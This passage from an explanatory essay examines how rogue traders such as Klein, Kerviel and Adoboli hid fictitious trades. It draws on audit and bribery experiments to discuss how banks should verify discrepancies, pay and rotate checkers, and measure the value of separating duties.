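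A simpler solution is to stop traders from editing trades. FINRA reported in 2008 that some firms let only middle-office or back-office staff enter cancellations and corrections. This adds work, especially on a busy desk, but Klein would have had to ask other staff to move his clearing dates thousands of times, and any of them could have asked why the trades never cleared.

### What Macquarie knew and what it changed

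British regulators had warned banks about these weaknesses 12 years before Klein's first false trade. After the Société Générale fraud came to light in 2008, the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, published advice on rogue trading. According to Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*, the advice told firms to analyse cancelled and amended trades that had a large effect on profit, and to design reconciliations without gaps. Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks* reports that the regulator also wanted senior managers to know when a trader had a high number of such trades.

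Macquarie also had more specific warnings. Two external reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, criticised its controls against unauthorised trading. In February 2020 its internal auditors found that supervisors received no analysis of trends in cancelled, amended and backdated trades. The bank had also identified the design flaws in its comparison with the exchanges' records before the fraud began.

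Macquarie set up a programme called Project Papa to carry out the reviewers' recommendations. The project had few dedicated staff and no clear overall plan. Internal auditors did not begin a formal review of it until September 2021 and reported in January 2022, the month before the fraud came to light. The FCA concluded that Macquarie would probably have found the false trades much earlier if it had given the project proper priority. The FCA added in *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* (2024) that timely action could have greatly reduced the loss or avoided it.

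A different control, a routine risk report, exposed Klein. On 23 February 2022 he closed one of his fictitious trades and reopened it later the same day, and the report showed that this had breached a limit. He admitted the fraud at a meeting the next day and resigned. Macquarie unwound his positions within two days of the report, and the FCA later banned him from the industry.

Afterwards, Macquarie introduced monitoring specifically for deferred clearing dates and sharply reduced the risk limits for the products involved. The valuation team recommitted to getting all rates directly from brokers, with any exceptions going to a committee. The committee on cancelled and amended trades met again in March 2022. Several senior employees lost part of their profit share. The FCA does not present its list of changes as complete, and it does not say whether Macquarie changed the $50,000 threshold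 or stopped traders from amending their own trades.

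## Investigating discrepancies without relying on the trader's explanation

Macquarie's staff noticed several of Klein's false trades in the summer of 2020, but they asked Klein to explain them. Even when a bank gives trading and checking to different people, it can end up with self-verification if the checker gets the explanation for a mismatch from the trader.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale at the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 through one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. The bank had separate departments for trading, processing trades, accounting and risk. In July 2007 its accountants compared the bank's books with those of a subsidiary, ClickOptions, and found a difference of about €0.8 billion on Kerviel's trades. According to the court that tried him (Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, 2010), the accountants asked a team in the operations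 division, which contained the middle and back offices, and that team asked Kerviel. He replied that the trades were really with JP Morgan and Deutsche Bank and had been booked under the wrong name by mistake, and he forwarded two forged emails as proof. The operations team was independent of the trading floor, but the answer it gave the accountants was Kerviel's own explanation.

The fullest account of the fraud is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors. They worked while a criminal investigation was under way and could not question everyone involved.

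### Kerviel's hidden positions

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and worked in the middle office and then as a trading assistant before becoming a trader in January 2005. He dealt mainly in turbo warrants, options that become worthless if a share price or index crosses a set barrier. When the bank sold one to a client, his job was to make an offsetting trade, so that the bank earned a margin and carried little risk. From January 2007, the limit on his whole desk's net position was €125 million.

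His first large unauthorised position, in July 2005, was about €10 million of Allianz shares. By 30 June 2007 he had sold €28 billion of index futures, betting that share prices would fall. He closed that position in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and closed that too. His hidden profit for 2007 was €1.5 billion.

Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bet on a rise instead and built up a position of €49 billion. The bank discovered it on 20 January and sold it over the next three days in falling markets, losing €6.4 billion. The hidden profit reduced the final loss to €4.9 billion.

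Kerviel had to hide his gains as carefully as his losses, because nobody could have earned €1.5 billion within the desk's limits.

### How he balanced the books

While a position was open, Kerviel entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, as Klein later did at Macquarie, so that the bank's software showed no risk and no gain or loss. The inspectors counted 947 such trades by Kerviel, all of which he later cancelled. They warned that the list might be incomplete and might include a few honest booking errors.

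Once he had closed a position, its profit was final and he had no open position left to offset. He then entered a false purchase and a false sale of the same shares at different prices. The inspectors' example, from 1 March 2007, is a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company Solarworld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53:

2,266,500 × (€53 − €63) = −€22,665,000

The two trades left the bank with no Solarworld shares but a recorded loss of about €22.7 million, which cancelled out a real profit of the same size. The inspectors counted 115 such transactions.

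The inspectors' breakdown of his main portfolio shows how these entries changed his monthly results. It counts the Solarworld loss in February, although their example dates it to 1 March. The figures are in millions of euros, and the columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | February 2007 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Futures on the DAX, the German share index | +42.4 | −29.9 |
| Forwards on the DAX, nearly all fictitious | −21.7 | +6.1 |
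| Fictitious Solarworld trades | −22.6 | +22.6 |
| Everything else | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Recorded profit | +1.0 | +1.4 |

The false Solarworld loss hid about half of February's gain. Reversing it in March produced a false gain that offset most of that month's real loss. Anyone who looked only at the net result would have seen a trader making a small, steady profit.

Kerviel also used provisions, which are manual adjustments to recorded profit. Trading assistants normally made them to correct errors in the bank's valuation models, but the software let traders make them too. Most were for no more than a few hundred thousand euros. The inspectors found at least nine false ones, the largest for nearly €1.5 billion. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so one of €345.4 million could be entered on 7 November 2007 and removed the next day.

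The trader supported his answers to staff questions with forged emails on seven occasions. The inspectors later searched the bank's email archive and found that he had never received these emails. Staff could have made the same search in 2007, or written to the supposed senders.

### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors defined an alert as an email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. The table in an interim version of their report, attached to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), adds up to 75.

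Staff rarely broke the rules when they dealt with these alerts. The inspectors found one failure to follow procedure in the operations division and two in the team that investigated breaches of credit limits. The usual problem was that the procedure ended when the mismatch disappeared. Staff did not check whether Kerviel's explanation was true, and they generally informed a manager only if a procedure required it, even when the amounts were very large.

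In spring 2007, for example, staff found a difference of €142.8 million between the trading and accounting records. Kerviel blamed booking errors on some expired warrants and produced details of two of them. The corrections came to €156.8 million, which was more than the difference, so he produced two more deals that reduced the total by €13.9 million. All four deals were false, and he had put them together so that the total would almost match the difference.

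Market-risk staff raised 25 of the alerts. They attributed the anomalies to recurring problems recording trades in the computer systems, told Kerviel and his managers that he had exceeded a limit, and checked that the figure returned to normal.

The bank also received unsolicited outside evidence. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex sent two letters of inquiry about Kerviel's trading. In one question, Eurex mentioned purchases of 6,000 DAX futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance department did nothing to verify Kerviel's explanations except pass them to his manager, who did not react.

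Kerviel's trading also showed up in the margin payments. FIMAT, the firm that cleared the bank's futures in Frankfurt, sent a daily statement of the deposit required on each account. From April 2007 Kerviel's main account made up about a quarter of the deposits his division owed there, and in early November as much as 60%. But the staff who arranged the deposits looked only at the combined total and did not know that one of the accounts was his alone.

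The bank's board hired the accounting firm PwC to review the controls. PwC (2008) concluded that staff had confused clearing discrepancies with checking that the explanations and corrections were accurate. The bank also had no procedure for reviewing cancelled or amended trades, trades with distant start dates, or trades without a real trading partner. The inspectors thought such reviews would probably have exposed Kerviel.

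It would be unfair to blame all of this on incurious clerks, because trading volumes had doubled in a year and the middle office was short of staff throughout 2007. A clerk with hundreds of mismatches to clear will usually follow the written procedure and move on to the next one.

### Twelve days in January

At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding his €1.5 billion profit behind eight fictitious forwards with ClickOptions. In early January he changed the counterparty on the forwards to Baader, a small German broker, to avoid the monthly comparison with ClickOptions' books. He sent the middle office a false document setting out the terms.

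Société Générale had no agreement with Baader to exchange collateral, so the risk software treated the bank as heavily exposed if Baader failed. The risk department noticed this exposure on 7 January, and the next day a support employee asked Kerviel to explain it. She later admitted that she had not understood his answer. On 9 January he cancelled the trades and arranged for the large false provision to replace them. The alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

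The matter reopened because accountants in another department had an older copy of the data. They were calculating how much capital the bank needed, using a file the back office had sent on 8 January, the day before the eight trades were cancelled. On 15 January they found the trades in that file.

Over the next two days the accountants consulted several departments. A middle-office employee reassured them that his team had received confirmations of the trades, but Kerviel had forged them. Because one department had accepted the documents, the next treated them as evidence that someone had already checked.

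Kerviel also changed his story to answer each objection. On 17 January, after learning that the missing collateral agreement was the problem, he said the trades were really with Deutsche Bank, which did have such an agreement with Société Générale. This reduced the amount at issue to about €390 million. He supplied a forged Deutsche Bank email the next day. That evening a manager suggested calling his own contact at Deutsche Bank, and Société Générale's inspectors credit this call with revealing that the trades were fictitious.

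Twelve days had passed since the first alert. According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, Kerviel traded another €11.2 billion of futures on 17 and 18 January alone, increasing his exposure. By his own account, his overall result, including the hidden profit from 2007, stayed positive until the morning of 18 January. If a call to Baader on 8 January had led staff to the real position, it might therefore have saved the bank most of its loss.

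### The assistant and the managers

Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to the operations division, not the front office, and his job included the first check on Kerviel's trades. Almost 15% of the fictitious trades went into the system under the assistant's name. The assistant also recorded seven provisions of more than €50 million.

The inspectors reported signs that Kerviel's assistant had colluded with him. On 31 December 2007 the assistant had sent Kerviel an email with the figure €1,464,129,513 in its subject line. This was close to the hidden profit, and the inspectors believed that nobody could have calculated it without knowing about the fictitious trades. But they could not question him, and they left the matter to the courts. RTÉ's *SocGen trader's assistant charged* reports that judges charged him in August 2008 with complicity in entering false data. They cleared him a year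 later, according to a lawyer for the bank quoted in Transparency International BiH's *Trader faces trial over alleged $7B fraud* (2009).

The arrangement was weak even if the assistant was innocent. He entered trades on Kerviel's instructions and answered other departments' questions on his behalf. When the middle office asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant got an explanation from Kerviel and passed it on unchanged. The middle office could easily have mistaken Kerviel's own account for independent support.

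Kerviel told the police that he could not believe his superiors were unaware of the sums he was committing, since small positions could not have produced such profits. He listed more than a dozen warnings that they should have noticed, including the accounting discrepancies, the letters from Eurex and his taking only four days' holiday in 2007. He said that their passivity had encouraged him to continue.

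The inspectors replied that none of Kerviel's superiors knew the size of his positions or how he hid them. Part of what Kerviel told the police supports the inspectors. He admitted that his superiors would have made him reduce his positions if the positions had appeared without their false cover, so it is hard to believe that his superiors knowingly approved a position of €49 billion.

His complaint is more convincing as a description of poor supervision. His managers had tolerated smaller intraday bets on the market, which were not part of his job. His desk had no direct manager from mid-January to the start of April 2007, and in March he approved the results of his own main group of portfolios. He declared €25 million of profit for 2007 from trading with the bank's own money. The inspectors could trace only about €3 million of it to legitimate trades, and nobody had asked where the rest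 came from.

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, fraudulent data entry and forgery. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest criminal court, upheld his conviction but quashed the ruling on the damages he owed and sent that issue back for a new hearing.

### A procedure for discrepancies

A checker should look for outside evidence before asking the trader. In the July 2007 case, that meant contacting JP Morgan and Deutsche Bank through addresses the bank already held. The checker can use the trader's explanation to decide where to look, but should not close the case on it alone. Most mismatches are honest mistakes, and calling another bank about every mistyped price would waste a lot of time. A bank could let staff ask the trader first about small differences, as long as they still need an outside record to close the case. For large differences, staff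 should contact the other party first, so that the trader has no time to prepare a document.

Before anyone replies, the checker should write down what would settle the question. For the eight forwards, the checker might have written, "A confirmation from Baader's back office, sent directly to ours, showing the same amounts, dates and prices." When Kerviel named Deutsche Bank instead, his new explanation would have counted as a second discrepancy and left the first unresolved, because somebody still had to find out why the books listed Baader.

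Investigators can also ask what else would have to be true if the explanation were correct. In July 2007 Kerviel said that two forwards were actually with Deutsche Bank. If so, Société Générale and Deutsche Bank should have been exchanging collateral on them. According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, he talked the back office out of making the payment by promising to rebook the trades that day, which he never did. A clerk who had recorded that collateral was due would have had good reason to keep asking.

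A discrepancy should stay open even if the trader cancels or corrects the entry, because the change removes the mismatch without explaining why the entry was there. The checker can also look at what happens to the trader's recorded position. If a false purchase of 1,000 contracts was hiding a real sale of 1,000, cancelling the purchase should move the recorded position from zero to 1,000 contracts short. If it stays at zero, another entry has probably replaced the purchase, and the checker should find it.

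Someone needs to see all of a trader's discrepancies together. The 74 alerts about Kerviel came from eleven kinds of control, five of which produced three alerts or fewer. Société Générale's inspectors believed that he varied his methods partly to avoid dealing repeatedly with the same people. A clerk who saw one odd trade had little reason to suspect fraud, but a person who received every alert would have seen nearly four a month about Kerviel, many of them closed because staff accepted his explanation. This person should work outside the trading division and compare traders, since a busy desk may produce many honest errors.

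### UBS and the breaks that Adoboli cleared

The Swiss bank UBS had studied the Société Générale fraud before it suffered a similar one, and in July 2008 it reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading. The reviewers found no weakness that a trader could systematically exploit over a long period, but they suggested a closer look at the business in exchange-traded funds (ETFs). In a follow-up in December 2010, UBS decided against this because internal auditors had recently examined the ETF desk.

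Kweku Adoboli worked on that desk in London. He lost $2.3 billion in 2011, mainly on share-index futures, according to the notice on UBS that the FCA's predecessor issued in November 2012. He hid his real positions in three ways:

- He recorded futures trades with an unnamed "internal" partner. The software did not require a matching entry from anyone else in the bank.
- He delayed entering real futures trades in the front office's risk system, which let him manipulate the recorded profit.
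- He entered fictitious ETF trades, some of them with settlement dates far in the future.

The bank's reconciliations did find some of these entries. One false internal trade appeared as a break every day from mid-July until August, when Adoboli reversed it. A junior employee had accepted his explanation. The operations division closed the break without investigating further, and product control never heard about it.

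On 19 August Adoboli's supervisor learned of more one-sided internal trades. Adoboli said he had been too busy to enter some ETF trades and had used internal futures as a stand-in. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but did not properly investigate whether the ETF trades existed. They treated a possible fraud as bad bookkeeping, much as Barings' treasurer had done with Leeson's round-number requests.

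Escalating a discrepancy is not enough if the evidence stays the same. UBS found a break of 209 million Swiss francs from Adoboli's desk in its July accounts. Staff escalated it to senior managers on 19 August and formally asked Adoboli for an explanation on 24 August. A risk committee discussed it and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the break himself on 31 August, and operations staff confirmed the next day that the position was zero, two weeks before UBS discovered the fraud.

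During August he also asked product control to leave gains and losses totaling $1.6 billion out of the daily figures. A junior controller agreed without adequately questioning him or telling a superior.

UBS had software to report cancelled, amended and late trades to supervisors. The reports on ETFs went to the desk's previous supervisor, who was no longer responsible for it. The reports on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the traders on the desk, including Adoboli.

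The regulator fined UBS £29.7 million. A jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The court sentenced him to seven years in prison, and the FCA banned him from the industry in 2015.

### The interval between entry and check

Kerviel and Adoboli both relied on the time between entering a trade and the bank's first chance to check it. A proper check would expose a fictitious trade, but until then the trade can hide the trader's real risk. The trader cancels it just before the check and enters another in its place.

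Each of Kerviel's false entries gave him a different amount of time:

| False entry | When the bank would check it |
|---|---|
| Trade with a distant start date | About five days before that date |
| Trade with ClickOptions | At the monthly comparison of the two companies' books |
| Trade with "pending" or nobody as the other party | When the middle office asked about the missing name |
| Provision | At the end of the month |

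A trade due to start in 30 days therefore gave him about 25 days before anyone asked the other party to confirm it. He could have hidden a position for a year with about 15 such trades, each replacing the one before. He preferred to leave out the other party's name, perhaps because the system kept trades without one from reaching the back office. Of the 947 fictitious trades that offset open positions, 689 listed the other party as "pending" or listed nobody.

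This is why delayed dates recur in trading frauds. Adoboli used distant settlement dates, and Klein used future clearing dates. At Allfirst, Rusnak instead entered options that expired the same day, before anyone would normally ask about them.

One response is to check sooner. Market practice allowed banks to wait until a few days before a trade's start date to confirm it, but a back office can ask for confirmation on the day of the deal. Even a daily check at five o'clock is little use if the trader can cancel an entry at half past four and restore it at six.

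A safer control prevents the trader from choosing which version of a trade the checker sees. If the software keeps a copy of every original entry, the back office can confirm trades from those copies, including a sample of those since cancelled. Deutsche Bank could have said whether it had made a particular trade on 12 December even if Kerviel had deleted it on the 13th. The accountants who reopened his case in January 2008 happened to have such a copy because their file was a week old.

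## Choosing, paying and rotating the checker

A copy of every original entry is useful only if the person reading it is willing to report what it shows. Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to Société Générale's operations division but took instructions from Kerviel, and the bank's inspectors suspected the assistant of helping him.

A checker's independence depends partly on who can appoint, pay and dismiss them. A clerk whose bonus the trader decides, or an auditor who needs the client to renew a contract, may lose money by finding something wrong. Findings also have to reach somebody who can act on them and has no stake in the trading. Barings' settlement staff in Singapore reported to Leeson, so any doubts they had about account 88888 would have gone to him. Even a checker free of these pressures may depend on the worker for evidence, or share so much of the worker's training that both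 overlook the same problems.

A manager can test an arrangement by asking what would happen to the checker's pay, job and working day after an unwelcome report.

### Checkers who miss the same entries

A bank that has missed a fraud may be tempted to add a second checker. If each overlooks 10% of false entries, the share that both overlook ranges from 1%, when their oversights are unrelated, to 10%, when they overlook the same ones. A formula gives the values in between:

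chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share that each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same entries.

| Correlation (r) | Share that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 false entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

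A correlation of 0.5 is like having the second checker copy the first one's verdict on half of the entries and judge the rest independently. The pair misses 10% of the false entries in the copied half and 1% in the other half, or 5.5% overall.

A less accurate checker from outside the team can be more useful than a very accurate one from within it. If the first checker misses 10% of false entries and the second misses 30%, but their misses are unrelated, only 3% get past both. Two people who learned from the same manual, or two AI models trained on similar data, may well miss many of the same entries.

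Deceit is worse because a liar can raise p, the share of cases a single reader misses. If a trader forges confirmations well enough to fool any careful reader, p is 100% and both readers miss every forgery, whatever the correlation between their errors. Adding a third or fourth reader doesn't help unless they have evidence from another source.

### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

Some of the best evidence on who should pay the checker comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

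Plants with a high potential to pollute had needed yearly audits since 1996. Private firms visited each plant in the study three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules appeared to guard well against inaccurate audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

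But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most of the plants in the study were textile factories, where a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

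- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
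- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot) from boilers, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

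The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and that a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work. Two results hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the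 old system.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' rechecks. Duflo and her colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate, certified companies, and many still reported what their clients wanted. A bank could come closest to the new system by paying its control staff from a budget that the trading desk doesn't influence and having someone else repeat a random sample of their checks.

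### When silence pays better than reporting

A worker can still offer a bribe to a checker who is paid from an independent budget. The economist Jean Tirole published a model of this problem in 1986. An earlier version is Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In the model, a principal owns the organisation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal.

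The agent knows how easy the job is, but the principal does not. Sometimes the supervisor finds proof that the job is easy, and can show it to the principal or hide it. The agent wants it hidden, because the principal will then accept less effort for the same pay. The agent may therefore be willing to share the gain with the supervisor.

Suppose a trader will lose a $100,000 bonus if a clerk reports a mismatch, and the clerk will earn $20,000 for reporting it. Any secret payment between those two sums makes them both better off than an honest report would. To remove the temptation, the bank has to satisfy this condition:

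clerk's reward for reporting ≥ trader's gain from the clerk's silence

The bank can raise the reward, which is expensive if the trader has a lot to lose. It can also pay smaller bonuses so that the trader gains less from silence, though this weakens the incentive to work hard. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce supervision and communication within an organisation.

A trader who bribes the clerk checking the trades can't enforce the deal in court, so the clerk may take the money and report the trader anyway. People who expect to deal with each other for years can rely on trust instead, which is one argument for rotating checkers.

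In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. But a real clerk who is paid $20,000 for every suspicious trade he reports might start reporting innocent ones. The Gujarat bonuses avoided this problem because auditors earned them when their findings agreed with an independent recheck, regardless of how many violations they found.

In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended the model to separate paying a supervisor to misreport a finding from paying one not to look. They found that the principal can ignore the second kind when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. It may be a more serious risk when checking is costly, and it is hard to prove because the checker has written nothing false. A bank can require evidence that each check took place, such as a recording of the call to the other bank.

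Some checkers overlook cheating without being bribed. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could cheat for money, and assigned each a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. A second study found these benefits when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense. A clerk who approves a colleague's trades without checking them may similarly gain the colleague's friendship. If software picks the trades to check at random, the colleague has less reason to take a check as a sign of distrust.

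### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle

Many organisations require two employees to approve the same transaction. Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely (2024) describe this "four-eyes principle" from the point of view of a dishonest bank cashier, who would rather steal alone but needs an accomplice. The rule should make theft harder if each employee decides independently, but several experiments suggest that people often don't decide independently.

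In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 people played a bribery game for real money. A player acting as a client could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, and the experimenter tripled whatever the client sent. An official who accepted could then do the client a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the client 16 and took 24 from the public. The public's loss fell either on other participants or on a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

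In some sessions two officials decided together, and each could veto the deal. If they disagreed twice, they had a minute to exchange messages, and if they still disagreed the honest choice applied. With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. If two officials had decided independently, each as corruptible as an official acting alone, about 6% (25% × 25%) would have succeeded. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it.

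The most likely explanation for this result is that working with a partner made the officials more willing to take part. Schikora read their messages and found that arguments about making money crowded out concern for the public. Correlation between the two officials' choices cannot explain the result alone. If each had been willing to make a corrupt deal 25% of the time, the pair could have agreed on at most 25% of deals, even if they always made the same choice. Clients offered slightly larger bribes to pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant in the version with full bribes.

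Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found more corruption among groups than individuals. Their experiment took place in China and Germany, and the pattern held for both bribe payers and bribe takers.

A second person can also reduce bribery. In an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026, *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*) found that bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present. They attribute the fall to people's belief that the monitor would expose them. This is compatible with Schikora's result because Schikora's second official helped decide whether to take a bribe and earned money from it, while the monitor's role was to report and punish bribery.

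Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested how a shared reward affects lying. One player rolled a die in private and reported a number. A second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds. Honest players would match about one time in six.

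| Arrangement | Share of rounds with matching reports |
|---|---|
| Honest reports (expected) | 16.7% |
| Second player earns €1 whatever happens | 41.5% |
| One person makes both rolls and keeps the reward | 55% |
| Both players earn the number they match on | 81.5% |

Half of the second players in the main version reported a match in all 20 rounds. The first player's example seemed to matter. Five first players reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15 second players. Paying one player a fixed sum reduced the number of matches by a similar amount whichever player received it. A repeat in Britain also found less lying when the second player's pay was fixed.

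Neither player could see the other's die, so the second player could not really act as a checker, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a checker would spot a lie. It does suggest that a checker should not earn more when the worker reports good results. A clerk whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profit has an incentive to believe the trader's figures, and a fixed salary reduces that incentive.

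These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for a bank, where a false approval can end a career. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants, and no version punished dishonesty. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. They lied less in field studies than in laboratories and when their lies hurt a third party. Only one of the 123 versions let a worker pay a checker before the check, so there is little experimental evidence on the kind of deal Tirole described.

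### Mandatory leave

A fraud that needs daily attention may fail when the person running it is away. Klein at Macquarie had to keep postponing the clearing dates of his false trades, and Crundwell's secret account was discovered while she was on leave.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) advises US banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after several large trading losses, explaining that most frauds require "the continual presence of the wrongdoer". It revised the text slightly in October 2025.

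An absence works as a control only if somebody else does the job. Under the guidance, another employee should process the absent person's daily work, the bank should cut off their remote access, and colleagues should not carry out their instructions. Crundwell got round the last of these by having a relative or colleague set her mail aside.

A two-week holiday can be too short to expose a fraud. Rusnak's fictitious options lasted about a month, so he could have entered a new pair just before leaving and replaced it when he returned. The guidance calls for an absence long enough for all pending transactions to clear, which for a month-long option means at least a month. An easier alternative is for the stand-in to confirm every open trade with the other party on the first day.

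BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?* points out that the two-week vacation guidance is not a law or a regulation, and banks can grant exceptions if they document them and tell their internal auditors. In *Two-week vacation requirement*, a 2018 discussion on a bankers' forum, Witmer wrote that he had not seen a bank require two consecutive weeks in a while, and that banks with a rule typically required one. That is one person's impression, but a one-week absence would give a stand-in even less time to see trades fall due.

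Leave also costs money, because somebody has to learn the absent person's job well enough to notice anything odd. A stand-in who only keeps the work moving may process a fraudster's entries without question. The Federal Reserve recognises the burden on smaller banks and suggests they might continuously rotate assignments instead.

### How often to change the checker

Rotating checkers gives a trader less time to befriend or bribe any one of them, and brings in people who have not yet learned to ignore familiar oddities. But each change also loses the old checker's experience. If a new checker misses 25% of false entries in the first three months and 10% after that, a bank that changes checkers every year will miss about 14% on average, while one that changes them every three years will miss about 11%. However, a checker whom a trader wins over on the first day can protect a fraud for up to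 three years under the slower rotation, compared with one year under the faster.

How often checkers should rotate depends on how long the work takes to learn. Duflo and her colleagues suggest that financial auditors may need assignments longer than a year because learning a client's books is expensive. A clerk who compares trade tickets with an exchange's list could rotate more often. A bank can also replace half a team at a time so newcomers work beside people who know the job.

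Rotating the checker does little if the party being checked chooses the replacement. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant when they were filing false reports, but the plant could then hire another lenient firm.

Moving people between checking and trading can produce traders who know the routines meant to catch them. Kerviel learned them in the middle office before he became a trader, and Iguchi learned them during eight years of back-office paperwork. A bank can avoid this risk by rotating staff only among checking jobs.

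## Measuring how much separation reduces fraud and what it costs

Rotating checkers and paying them from a separate budget costs money, so a bank would like to know how much fraud this prevents. It can't estimate that from the records of Barings, Allfirst and Société Générale, because people studied those banks only after their controls had failed. Reports on fraud also leave out traders who decided against a fictitious trade because a clerk in another department would have seen it, and frauds that nobody has found.

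### What the famous cases leave out

Leeson's account 88888 is strong evidence that a trader who runs settlements can hide a loss for more than two years. To estimate how much risk his dual role added, an investigator would also have to count the offices that combined trading and settlements and had no fraud. The count could start with the small Singapore brokers in the Deloitte case.

Counts of discovered fraud can understate how much separating duties prevents, because separation may also expose more of the frauds that remain. Suppose fraud starts each year in 2% of offices that combine trading and booking, where 30% of frauds are discovered, and in 1% of offices that separate them, where 60% are discovered. Discovered frauds would then amount to 0.6% of offices a year in both groups, even though fraud is half as common in the offices that separate duties.

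| | Duties combined | Duties separated |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Frauds that start | 20 | 90 |
| Frauds that come to light | 6 | 54 |
| Known frauds per 1,000 offices | 6 | 6 |

In this example, separating duties halves fraud, but the effect does not appear in the known frauds. Nine in ten of them happened in offices with separated duties, and the rate of known fraud is the same in offices with and without separation.

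A fair comparison requires two groups of similar organisations that differ only in how they divide duties, and a way to find fraud in both groups that doesn't depend on the organisations' own controls. Duflo's pollution experiment met both conditions, but office fraud is much rarer than the false pollution readings it studied. If separation cut the yearly rate of fraud from 1% of offices to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 offices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

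### A second approval for risky mortgages

Bad loans are more common than frauds, which makes them easier to study. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied 75,000 mortgage applications to one bank. If an applicant's figures looked risky enough, the bank required approval from a risk manager as well as the loan officer. The cut-off was sharp, so Berg could compare applications just above and just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. The bank also moved the cut-off during the study period, which allowed a second comparison. The risk managers' involvement cut default rates by more than half.

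In a 2014 working version, Berg explains that banks deliberately give loan officers and risk managers opposing incentives, rewarding loan officers for volume and holding risk managers responsible for risk. In slides from the same year, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely blocked a candidate, but his presence was enough to make the others behave properly.

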